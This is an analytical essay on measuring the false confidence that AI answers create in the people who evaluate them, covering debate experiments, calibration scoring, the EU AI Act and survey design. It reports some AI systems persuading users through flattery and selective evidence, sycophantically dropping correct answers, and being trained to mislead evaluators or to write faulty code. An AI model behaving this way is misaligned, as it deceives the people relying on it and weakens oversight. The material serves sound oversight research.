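People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They were also four points more accurate overall, but that difference could be due to chance, and neither group beat the model, which was right 75% of the time. The Brier score of those who had read both arguments was significantly worse. Both groups' scores are probably on a scale twice as large as the one used so far, because scores this high would otherwise be hard to reconcile with accuracy of around 70%. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both options, which doubles the score.

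Which method does better therefore depends on the measure. The conference version by Recchia and colleagues reports the accuracy figures but not the Brier scores, so someone who read only that version would have no reason to think showing both arguments had a drawback.

The worse score of people who had read both sides' arguments could come from too much doubt about right answers, so it doesn't show that the arguments created false confidence. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the model and usually deferred to it, which helped their score because the model was usually right. People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer.

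A simplified example, on the usual scale, shows how this can happen. Suppose two evaluators each judge four answers from an AI that gets three right:

- The first gives every AI answer an 80% chance of being right. She gets three out of four right, and her Brier score is (3 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 4 = 0.19.
- The second considers both sides and picks the right answer every time, but is never more than 55% sure. Her Brier score is 0.45² = 0.2025, which is worse.

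The first evaluator is 5 points overconfident and the second is 45 points underconfident. A developer who wants to reduce false confidence or get accurate verdicts should prefer the second evaluator's method, but the first has the better Brier score. The ranking also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right only half the time, the first evaluator's score would worsen to 0.34 while the second's stayed the same. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that their result may not hold when the model is less reliable.

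The experiment also shows why an oversight method needs to do more than beat consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people did better with any oversight method than with a leading model that simply argued for the answer it thought was right. If an AI is right 95% of the time and people know it, a debate that leaves judges 84% accurate is worse than accepting the AI's answer. Debate is more promising when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or when it might have a reason to deceive.

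### Online research can add to confidence in wrong answers

People could also check an AI's answer against other sources. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. Each person gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

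Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, and researching it made them more confident still, even when it was wrong. The same thing happened with a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Some people seem to have treated finding no contrary evidence as evidence that the AI was right. One participant who became surer of a wrong answer wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

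Greater confidence in wrong answers doesn't by itself show false confidence. People moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so their research was of some use. But it doesn't seem to have made them more accurate than the AI. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have been right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research in total, people who saw only the AI's answers averaged 74%, and those who also had the research points averaged 73%. Much of the confidence they gained from their research was probably unearned.

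The research points may have failed because they were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who researched all six would have spent most of their time on points that probably wouldn't expose the mistake, and found plenty of material that fitted the AI's answer.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them got about 90% and 88% right, better than everyone who had seen the AI's answers, while two others got only 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly chosen, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI held anyone back. But it suggests that for people who could search the web, the AI's answers may have added little accuracy and mainly changed their confidence.

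### Asking the AI to defend its answer

Questioning an AI is easier than researching its answer, but it may produce more persuasion instead of a correction. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers examined all 4,339 prompts and the tactics GPT-4 used in its replies. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually supported it with more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them.

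This is close to consultancy, except that nobody had told GPT-4 to defend a particular answer. It also fits the errors in the consultancies about science-fiction stories. Judges there most often answered wrongly because they had failed to get the important evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. This was a factor in 52% of the errors with human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and in 74% of those with AI consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment. A judge who receives no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

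Walsh describes what GPT-4 wrote but reports no measurements of the consultants' confidence or accuracy. An AI defending a right answer against mistaken objections would write much the same things, and its persuasion could then improve calibration. The persistence may also be specific to GPT-4, which is now old. Naveed and Fain's sycophancy tests showed that other models do the opposite and give up right answers when a user objects.

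An AI can also help people check without arguing for anything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people rated whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, with different amounts of help from an AI assistant. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed them its verdicts and confidence scores, but not when it showed only search results and extracts from sources. Showing only this evidence also worked best when the researchers combined the human ratings with the AI's own, probably because people who formed their own opinions could catch errors the AI had missed. These results concern reliance, so people who saw only the evidence may still have been too sure of the conclusions they drew from it.

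## When false confidence causes harm

People who use an AI at work rarely check every answer. They check when an error seems likely or serious enough to justify the effort. False confidence can harm them by leading them to skip a check they needed, but it doesn't always change what they do.

### When to skip a check

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI which spare part fits each customer's machine. She can look the part up in a catalogue, which costs her some time and, for simplicity, catches every error. If she skips the check, she expects to lose (1 − confidence) × the loss from an error. If she checks, she pays the cost of checking. Skipping is cheaper when

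Confidence > 1 − (cost of checking / loss from an error)

Suppose a check costs $1 and sending the wrong part costs $10. The threshold for skipping a check is then 1 − 1/10 = 90% confidence. The AI is right 80% of the time. If the shopkeeper is 80% sure of its answers, she checks them all and pays $100 per hundred answers. If its fluent explanations have made her 95% sure, she skips every check and loses $10 on each of the 20 errors, or $200 per hundred answers.

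If an error costs only $4, the threshold falls to 75%. She should then skip the checks whether she is 80% or 95% sure. She loses $80 either way, so the same false confidence costs her nothing extra.

The table shows what she does at other levels of confidence and for other losses, and how much she loses per hundred answers. The AI is right 80% of the time in every case.

| Loss from an error | Threshold | 65% sure | 80% sure (calibrated) | 95% sure | 99% sure |
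|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 75% | Checks, $100 | Skips, $80 | Skips, $80 | Skips, $80 |
| $10 | 90% | Checks, $100 | Checks, $100 | Skips, $200 | Skips, $200 |
| $50 | 98% | Checks, $100 | Checks, $100 | Checks, $100 | Skips, $1,000 |
| $200 | 99.5% | Checks, $100 | Checks, $100 | Checks, $100 | Checks, $100 |

False confidence costs the shopkeeper money only when the threshold lies between the confidence she should have and the confidence she has. With $10 errors, going from 89% to 91% sure costs her $100, but going from 91% to 100% costs her nothing more.

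Near certainty is still more dangerous than mild overconfidence, because it leads the evaluator to skip checks even when errors are more expensive. If she is 95% sure, she starts checking once an error costs more than $20, so skipping checks never costs her more than $400 per hundred answers. If she is 99% sure, she doesn't start until an error costs more than $100, so skipping checks can cost her $2,000 per hundred answers.

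The proposal compares people with and without the AI, which can again change whether the AI counts as harmful. Suppose the shopkeeper's own guesses are right 60% of the time, and she knows it. If each error costs $10, she would check every guess without the AI and pay $100. An AI that leaves her 80% right and 95% sure leads her to skip the checks and lose $200, so she is $100 worse off even though the AI is more accurate than she is. If each error costs $4, she would still pay $100 to check every guess without the AI, but with it she skips the checks and loses $80. She is then $20 better off, although the AI causes the same 15 points of false confidence.

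### Harm when the stakes vary

Developers usually don't know what people will do with an answer, so they can't calculate one threshold. They can still estimate the average harm over many decisions. Suppose an error always costs $10, and a check is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $10. The shopkeeper should skip checks that cost more than $2. If she is 95% sure, she skips those that cost more than $0.50. She therefore makes a mistake whenever a check costs between $0.50 and $2, which happens 15% of the time, and each mistake costs her $0.75 on average. That comes to about $0.11 per answer. In general,

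Average extra loss = loss from an error × (confidence − accuracy)² / 2

The squared gap is the calibration part of the Brier score, which is a good reason to report that score. If the stakes vary evenly, the squared gap measures the average harm, so doubling someone's overconfidence quadruples the harm. Real stakes probably vary less evenly, since most questions people ask a chatbot may matter very little while a few matter a great deal.

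The rule also assumes that checking works. If a check caught only half the errors, the shopkeeper with $10 errors would pay $100 for checks and still lose $100 on the errors she missed. She would lose the same $200 if she skipped the checks, so false confidence would cost her nothing. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers may have been in this position, because their online research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted the AI's answers.

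People don't follow such rules exactly, either, so their stated confidence only roughly predicts what they will do. In the film experiment with money at stake, it paid to answer only if you were more than 50% sure. People with the AI were surer and answered more often, as the rule predicts. But people without it still answered 79% of the questions, which is more than is possible with their average confidence of 37.7% if everyone had followed the rule. And the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning acted on information they later called insufficient.

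### Harm in itself, cause or warning sign

A direct measure of harm should rise and fall with the harm, but the shopkeeper's 15 points of false confidence cost her $100 in one case and nothing in another. So although researchers measure false confidence in the people the AI has misled, it can be a direct measure of harm only if it is bad for the shopkeeper even when she loses nothing.

Some people think an AI that distorts someone's beliefs wrongs them whatever follows, because people have an interest in seeing the world accurately. If someone asks what car Monica drives and the AI leaves them sure of the wrong answer, it has failed them even if they never mention it to anyone. Others think only outcomes count, and would say that a false belief about a fictional car harms nobody until somebody acts on it.

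El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, make room for both concerns. The paper, mostly by researchers at Google, divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of harm:

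- Process harm comes from the way an AI persuades someone. Only manipulation causes it, and it can occur even if everything turns out well.
- Outcome harm comes from what happens afterwards. Rational persuasion can cause it too, for example if an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder.

They focus on process harm, partly because outcomes are hard to predict and vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. People also disagree less about whether manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad.

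False confidence doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a result of persuasion rather than part of the process, and it may not lead to any bad outcome. It also doesn't prove that anyone was manipulated. Suppose two people are both 95% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time. An AI invented evidence to convince the first. The second read an honest statement that the AI was right 80% of the time and ignored it. Their calibration is identical, but only the first can complain about how the AI treated her.

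This is a problem for the view that distorted beliefs are wrong in themselves. In the most plausible version of that view, the wrong is manipulation, and developers can't use a measure of calibration to distinguish manipulation from an honest misunderstanding. They can, however, use it to decide where to look for manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways an AI can manipulate people, and the gardener's overconfidence would have revealed that her chatbot was cherry-picking.

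People who care only about outcomes also have a reason to measure false confidence, because it appears before the losses do. Doctors measure blood pressure for a similar reason. High blood pressure contributes to strokes, but many people who have it never suffer one, and doctors need to know more about a patient to estimate the risk. False confidence likewise causes harm in some decisions and is a warning sign in many others, so, like blood pressure, it is an indirect measure of harm.

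### Impaired decisions in EU law

European law also requires more than a distorted belief. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems in Article 5, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide that ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
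3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act therefore combines process and outcome, and neither is enough alone. The condition about informed decisions comes closest to false confidence. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the available options and the risks and benefits of each. The shopkeeper who is 95% sure thinks the risk of error is 5% when it is 20%, so she has misunderstood an important risk. But the impairment must be substantial, and the Act doesn't define it in terms of confidence or calibration.

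Most of the experiments in which AI outputs raised people's false confidence would probably fail the other conditions. The AI that gave Monica a Fiat was hallucinating, and the Commission says an AI that incidentally presents false information may not count as deceptive, especially if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and nobody uses the system in a sensitive field such as health, education or elections. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

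The law doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit RLHF. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. A chatbot that passed on only favourable reports could therefore be deceptive, although it would still have to cause significant harm to break the law. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

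The Act addresses automation bias separately, in its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty until December 2027 for uses such as the administration of justice, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

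Awareness is a modest requirement. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong recommendations just as often when a screen told them to verify each one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives a doctor two minutes per scan could make any on-screen warning from the provider ineffective.

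Article 14 is also about reliance, which can be excessive without any false confidence. A company could comply with the article without measuring how sure its users are. Such measurements could still be useful evidence, for example if a regulator wanted to show that an AI had impaired people's understanding of a risk.

### Persuasion that improves beliefs

If an AI persuades someone of something true, a measure of persuasion alone could make a benefit look like a harm. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the evidence that convinced them. The model then argued against the theory and answered each person's evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It also occurred among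 people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and participants' belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

This AI was highly persuasive, but it seems to have done good. Someone who was 80% sure of a false theory and became 20% less sure would now be 64% sure. Her Brier score on that theory would improve from 0.64 to 0.41, although she would still be badly wrong. The method was also honest. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. The conversations therefore look like rational persuasion by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

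To show that such an AI improves calibration generally, researchers would also have to test it on surprising claims that are true, since governments and companies do sometimes conspire. An AI that made people doubt every accusation equally would make their beliefs about false theories more accurate but their beliefs about real scandals less accurate.

Manipulation can also lead people to the truth. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about his body. If an AI did this, the client might rightly become more confident that exercise is good for him, and a measure of calibration would record an improvement. Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself would still object, though El-Sayed and colleagues note that other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

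Researchers could detect some manipulation of this kind by asking people about the supporting claims as well as the conclusion. If an AI invented a statistic to convince someone that exercise is healthy, she would be right about exercise but wrong about the statistic. Shaming is harder to detect because it doesn't have to create any false beliefs.

The choice of question matters for honest persuasion too. In another of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an adult is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The adult would be rightly confident if researchers asked whether the meal was nutritious, but far too confident if they asked whether it was safe for this child. Researchers who want to measure harm should ask about the belief that people will act on, which may not be the one the AI argued for.

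### Fear and dependence

Some harmful outputs don't affect calibration. Suppose a chatbot reminds an anxious man every evening that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance his headaches are caused by a brain tumour. The figure is correct and he believes it, so he is perfectly calibrated, but the reminders keep him awake. Correcting his beliefs wouldn't help, because they are already accurate.

The Commission's guidelines include harms of this kind. One example is a system that makes people anxious with background sounds or images, influencing their behaviour to the point of significant harm. Another is a chatbot designed to exploit its users' emotional dependency through advertisements that push them into damaging financial decisions. A lonely user might know exactly what a subscription costs and how little she will use it, but buy it anyway because she doesn't want to disappoint her AI companion.

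A good calibration result doesn't rule out these harms, so developers would need other measures, such as how anxious people are, how much they spend, and whether they can stop using the product when they want to.

### Too little confidence

An AI can also leave people too unsure to use good advice. If the shopkeeper is only 65% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time, she checks every part even when each error costs $4. She pays $100 for the checks instead of losing $80 to errors. When the stakes vary evenly, 15 points of underconfidence costs as much on average as 15 points of overconfidence, because the formula squares the gap between confidence and accuracy.

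*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared AIs that overstated and understated how likely they were to be right. People accepted more wrong advice when the AI overstated its confidence and rejected more correct advice when it understated it. Overstating and understating confidence both worsened the results of working with the AI. Fregosi and colleagues' low-confidence labels also led people to reject correct answers.

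Underconfidence that only leads to an unnecessary check does no more harm than the check itself, but it is more dangerous when it leads people to do nothing. Suppose 100 people read in an AI's answer that their symptoms have a 20% chance of being serious, but the warning is so heavily qualified that they put the chance at 5%. Count a visit to the doctor as 1 unit of harm and an untreated serious illness as 10. The total harm is 100 units if they all go, and 200 if they all stay at home, because 20 of them have a serious illness that goes untreated.

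These people trusted the AI's warning too little and were overconfident that they were well. They were 95% sure, but only 80% of them were right. A measure of false confidence can therefore detect this harm if researchers ask people what they believe about their health. Asking only how much they trust the AI's warning would make their distrust look like reasonable caution.

A developer who tried only to reduce false confidence could make an AI hedge everything it said. Users would rarely be too sure of its answers, but they would often waste time checking them or ignore them. Developers should also count confidence that is too low as an error, which a proper scoring rule does automatically.

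### When overstated confidence helps

Since people often give advice too little weight, an AI that exaggerates its confidence might lead them to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with four kinds of two-option question. People judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and how much someone earned. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

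The researchers trained a model on 7,871 responses from 246 people to predict how people react to advice. People had changed their response only about half the time. The researchers then used the model to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. As a result, the AI recommended the same answers as before but displayed exaggerated confidence in them.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a woman is 65% sure that a painting is Baroque. The AI correctly classifies it as Romantic with 60% confidence, and she always moves her confidence halfway towards the AI's. She ends up 52.5% sure that the painting is Baroque, and is still wrong. If the AI displays 80% instead, she ends up 57.5% sure that it is Romantic, and is right. The exaggeration will also make her abandon some right answers, but she gains overall if the AI is right more often than she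 is when they disagree.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the exaggerated advice on 50 new American participants per task, and it made people more accurate on nearly every task. They also tested it on 50 British participants per task. With exaggerated advice, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Confidence also improved, on a measure that counted confidence in right answers as positive and confidence in wrong answers as negative.

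The advantage was larger where the advice was more accurate. On paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone. On sarcasm, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 73% for people alone. The researchers had told first-round participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. If they told later participants the same, people judging paintings had a reason to trust the advice less than was warranted, and the exaggeration may have partly corrected for this.

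This result weakens one version of the argument about harm. Developers can't assume an AI is harmful just because it sounds surer than it should, and the AI's calibration is a poor substitute for people's. But the result doesn't show that false confidence in people is harmless, because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't report whether people ended up overconfident. Someone who moves only halfway towards good advice may be underconfident even after the AI exaggerates its confidence, in which case the exaggeration would have improved their calibration.

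The finding also conflicts with *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, where overstated confidence made results worse. The accuracy of the advice may explain some of the difference, since exaggeration should help most when an AI is much more accurate than its users and they don't trust it enough. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, or people who had used such an AI long enough to notice that it exaggerates.

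Their participants also had no way to check an answer. They could only use the advice or keep their own guess, so pushing them towards better advice could not reduce checking. The shopkeeper can check answers in her catalogue. If she had to choose between the AI's answers and her own guesses, an exaggerated label that persuaded her to accept the AI's would raise her accuracy from 60% to 80%. But when she has the catalogue and each error costs $10, the same label could persuade her not to check, costing her an extra $100 per hundred answers.

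## Obstacles to measuring confidence

A researcher who wants to find out whether a shopkeeper is 95% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time has to ask how sure she is, get an honest reply and know which answers are right. Critics can reasonably ask whether the results would be reliable enough to use.

### Getting honest reports

People may overstate their confidence to earn more. Wen and colleagues paid the evaluators who judged programs $9 for a right verdict given with 100% confidence and $4 for a right one given with 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and saying "50%" always earned $2. An evaluator who is 75% sure that a program is faulty can expect 0.75 × $4 + 0.25 × $2 = $3.50 if she reports this honestly, but 0.75 × $9 + 0.25 × $1 = $7 if she claims to be certain. Even someone with no idea whether the program works would do best to claim certainty,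 which would earn $5 on average instead of the $2 for saying "50%".

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of "50%", and they acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule. Michael and colleagues did use one. Their judges' score for each debate was

Score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

The table compares the two schemes for someone who is 75% sure of her verdict. In the debate, she has asked for two more rounds.

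| What she reports | Expected pay for judging a program | Expected score for judging a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | −1.10 |
| 75% (honest) | $3.50 | −0.91 |
| 95% | Not an option | −1.24 |
| 100% | $7.00 | Unlimited loss |

The penalty for long debates doesn't give the evaluator a reason to misreport her confidence, because it takes 0.10 off her score whatever probability she reports. It only gives her a reason to stop when she would learn little from another round.

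People don't follow these incentives exactly. After the model's training, evaluators approved more wrong programs, mainly at 75% confidence, although claiming certainty would have paid better. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so scores affected only the judges' places on a leaderboard. A judge who cared only about coming first might have gambled on extreme probabilities.

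Even a proper scoring rule can distort what people report. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a hidden urn was red, such as 80%, and asked them to report it. The students could win $8, and their chance of losing was the squared gap between their report and the outcome, as in the Brier score. An honest report of 80% gave them an 84% chance of winning. Reporting 70% lowered this only to 83%, but raised their chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%.

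Students who saw these numbers gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who were told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning. False reports by students who saw the numbers tended to move towards 50%. Some explained that saying "50%" guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

This pull towards the middle could hide the harm that the proposal is meant to detect. If people are 50% sure without an AI and 95% sure with it, but those with the AI report only 85%, the AI will seem to have raised confidence by 35 points instead of 45. Danz and colleagues saw a real difference disappear in this way when they repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women about how they would rank in a tournament. The difference appeared again when participants didn't see the numbers behind the payment rule, but disappeared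 when they did.

In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed many tests of the rules used to pay people for reporting their beliefs, and concluded that the most popular rules discourage honest reports. Paying nothing isn't clearly better, since earlier studies found that people report beliefs more accurately when they are paid for accuracy. The best approach is probably to use a proper scoring rule, tell people truthfully that honesty will earn them the most, and give the payment figures only if they ask.

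### Side effects of asking

Asking people how sure they are may also change their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that their confidence ratings had encouraged guessing, and dropped them from the next experiment. Among people who had no AI and no money at stake, "don't know" answers rose from 17% to 32%. The next experiment also added reminders about payment, but only for people with money at stake, so the reminders can't explain this rise. But the two experiments had different participants, so dropping the ratings may not explain all of the rise.

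A baseline removes a side effect only if the effect is the same in both groups. People with the AI hardly ever said "don't know" in either experiment (1% and 2%), so asking for ratings could barely lower their rate, but it could lower the rate more among people without the AI. As a result, the AI seemed to reduce "don't know" answers by 16 points in the experiment with ratings and by 30 points in the one without.

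Psychologists disagree about how often confidence ratings change people's decisions. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* cites eight sources that support such an effect and two that don't.

The main problem may be how the confidence question is worded. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) compared people who rated their confidence during a task with people who rated something irrelevant. Another group rated the same irrelevant thing, but in a sentence that used the word "confident". The word itself seemed to change people's performance, while a confidence question that avoided it did not. Researchers could therefore ask "What is the chance that this answer is right?" Unlike a slider from "unsure" to "certain", this question also makes it clear that they want a probability.

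Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's may also lead them to defend that answer, as Yaniv's judges did, and trust the AI less than they normally would. To check for this, researchers could randomly ask some participants for a first answer and others only for a final one, and ask a third group no confidence questions. If all the groups are equally accurate and say "don't know" equally often, the questions probably had little effect on people's behaviour.

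### Where known answers come from

Researchers can calculate false confidence only on questions with known answers. Critics can object that a developer who has those answers can score the model directly and doesn't need to ask people anything.

Scoring a model against an answer key shows which of its answers are wrong, but not whether anyone believed them. A more serious problem is that most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. Developers have to measure confidence on questions that do have one, and hope that people respond to the AI similarly on the rest.

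Experts can supply known answers, but they make mistakes too. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, whether the answers marked as correct were right. The debaters judged about 10% ambiguous and 3% probably or definitely wrong. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

Errors in the answer key can make judges look overconfident. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of her answers and 95% of them are right, but the key is wrong on a random 7.5% of questions. With two options per question, her answers will match the key 0.95 × 0.925 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 88% of the time, so she will seem 7 points overconfident. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure also matched the key 88% of the time, so errors in the key may explain much of their apparent overconfidence. They probably don't explain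 all of it, because the judges were trying to predict the marked answer, and presumably fewer of them were that sure when a question was ambiguous.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves, so that they know where the errors are. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of a bad output in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them (AUROC 0.993), but little better than guessing on a model that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. Although the test didn't involve human evaluators, it is a good reason to use the model's own errors whenever possible.

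Predictions about the future also avoid the need for an expert answer key. If an AI persuades someone that parliament will pass a bill by March, nobody can score the AI or its reader until March. The answer will usually be clear then, but by then the developer may have replaced the model. A single surprise, such as an early election, can make many predictions wrong at once. Someone who is well calibrated about next month's politics may still be far too sure of an AI's medical advice.

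### When people become surer of their politics

Many political opinions can never be checked against a correct answer. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how much they supported gun control and how certain they were of their views. The researchers then randomly assigned them to conditions. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect.

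It is hard to say how much of this extra certainty was false. Whether to support gun control depends partly on how someone weighs freedom against safety, and there may be no correct way to weigh them. A person can also become more certain for good reasons, such as learning something relevant.

But opinions about gun control also depend on factual beliefs, such as whether a particular law reduced deaths, and researchers could measure people's confidence in those beliefs. This seems promising because Rathje and colleagues found that presenting facts one-sidedly caused the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were. Flattery mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

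Researchers can sometimes detect false confidence in a true-or-false claim without knowing whether the claim is true. Suppose 100 people think a law reduced gun deaths, 100 think it didn't, and all of them are 70% sure. They each talk to a chatbot that agrees with them, and become 80% sure. Whatever the truth is, exactly half of them are right, so the group's overconfidence has risen from 20 to 30 points. If the split were 120 to 80, at most 60% could be right, so the group would be at least 20 points overconfident after the conversations. The method is less useful when nearly everyone agrees, because then nearly everyone could be right.

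The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This added confidence is easier to call false, since a short chat about politics is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent. But it is overplacement, which the proposal doesn't try to measure.

Another option is to test the same kind of chatbot on a task that has a known answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* did this with the 2, 4, 6 puzzle, modelling its flattering chatbot's instructions on those of Rathje and colleagues. Such experiments can show that a chatbot's behaviour can mislead people, but they can't show how much of anyone's certainty about gun control is unjustified.

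### When errors are rare

As models improve, researchers have fewer errors to study. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 judgements of its answers will include about 20 errors, and chance alone could make that 12 or 28. The table shows how this affects two measurements. The margins of error are at the 95% level and assume independent judgements. The last column assumes that people believe about half of the AI's wrong answers.

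| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 judgements | Most overconfidence possible if people accept every answer | Margin for accuracy | Margin for the share of errors people believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 30 points | ±2.8 points | ±6 points |
| 10% | 100 | 10 points | ±1.9 points | ±10 points |
| 2% | 20 | 2 points | ±0.9 points | ±22 points |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.2 points | ±0.3 points | Too few errors to tell |

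As errors get rarer, estimates of accuracy become more precise, but the overconfidence researchers are looking for shrinks faster than the margin of error. Suppose two AIs are each wrong 2% of the time, and one leaves people overconfident by 2 percentage points and the other by 1. With 1,000 judgements of each AI, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.2 points, so the researchers couldn't tell which AI causes more overconfidence.

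Measuring how people respond to the errors themselves is even harder. To estimate within 10 percentage points the share of wrong answers that people believe, researchers need about 96 errors. At an error rate of 2%, that takes 4,800 judgements. If each took ten minutes, the time limit for judging a program in Wen and colleagues' study, the work would take 800 hours, compared with 150 hours for their whole human study.

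Developers can reduce the number of judgements needed by finding the errors first. They could automatically check many answers against a key, then show people a sample in which one answer in ten is wrong instead of one in 50. With this sample, 960 judgements would include 96 of wrong answers. The researchers would then give each wrong answer less weight when calculating average confidence, so that errors again counted for 2% of the total. People might notice the extra errors and become more suspicious than usual, so it would be safer not to tell them which answers were wrong until the end.

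A faulty answer key also matters more when the AI is accurate. If the AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 answers and the key is wrong on 10 others, a third of the AI's apparent errors will really be correct answers. People who rightly believed those answers would seem to have false confidence. Experts can fix most of this problem with fairly little work by rechecking only the 30 answers that disagree with the key.

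### How evaluators could game the measure

If developers reward evaluators for good calibration, evaluators can hide what they know by reporting their average success rate every time. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this strategy works on every calibration measure known before theirs. Replacing each of an evaluator's reports with the average of all her reports never increases her calibration error, whichever answers turn out to be right, and often reduces it.

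Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that removes this advantage:

1. Choose a random threshold between 0 and 100%, and divide the judgements into those below it and those at or above it.
2. In each group, add up the confidence, subtract the number of correct answers, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the total number of judgements.
4. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

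Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure of one answer and 50% sure of another, and these beliefs are accurate. She can report them honestly or say 70% for both.

| Expected result (lower is better) | Honest: 90% and 50% | Hiding: 70% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Hartline and colleagues' measure | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 |

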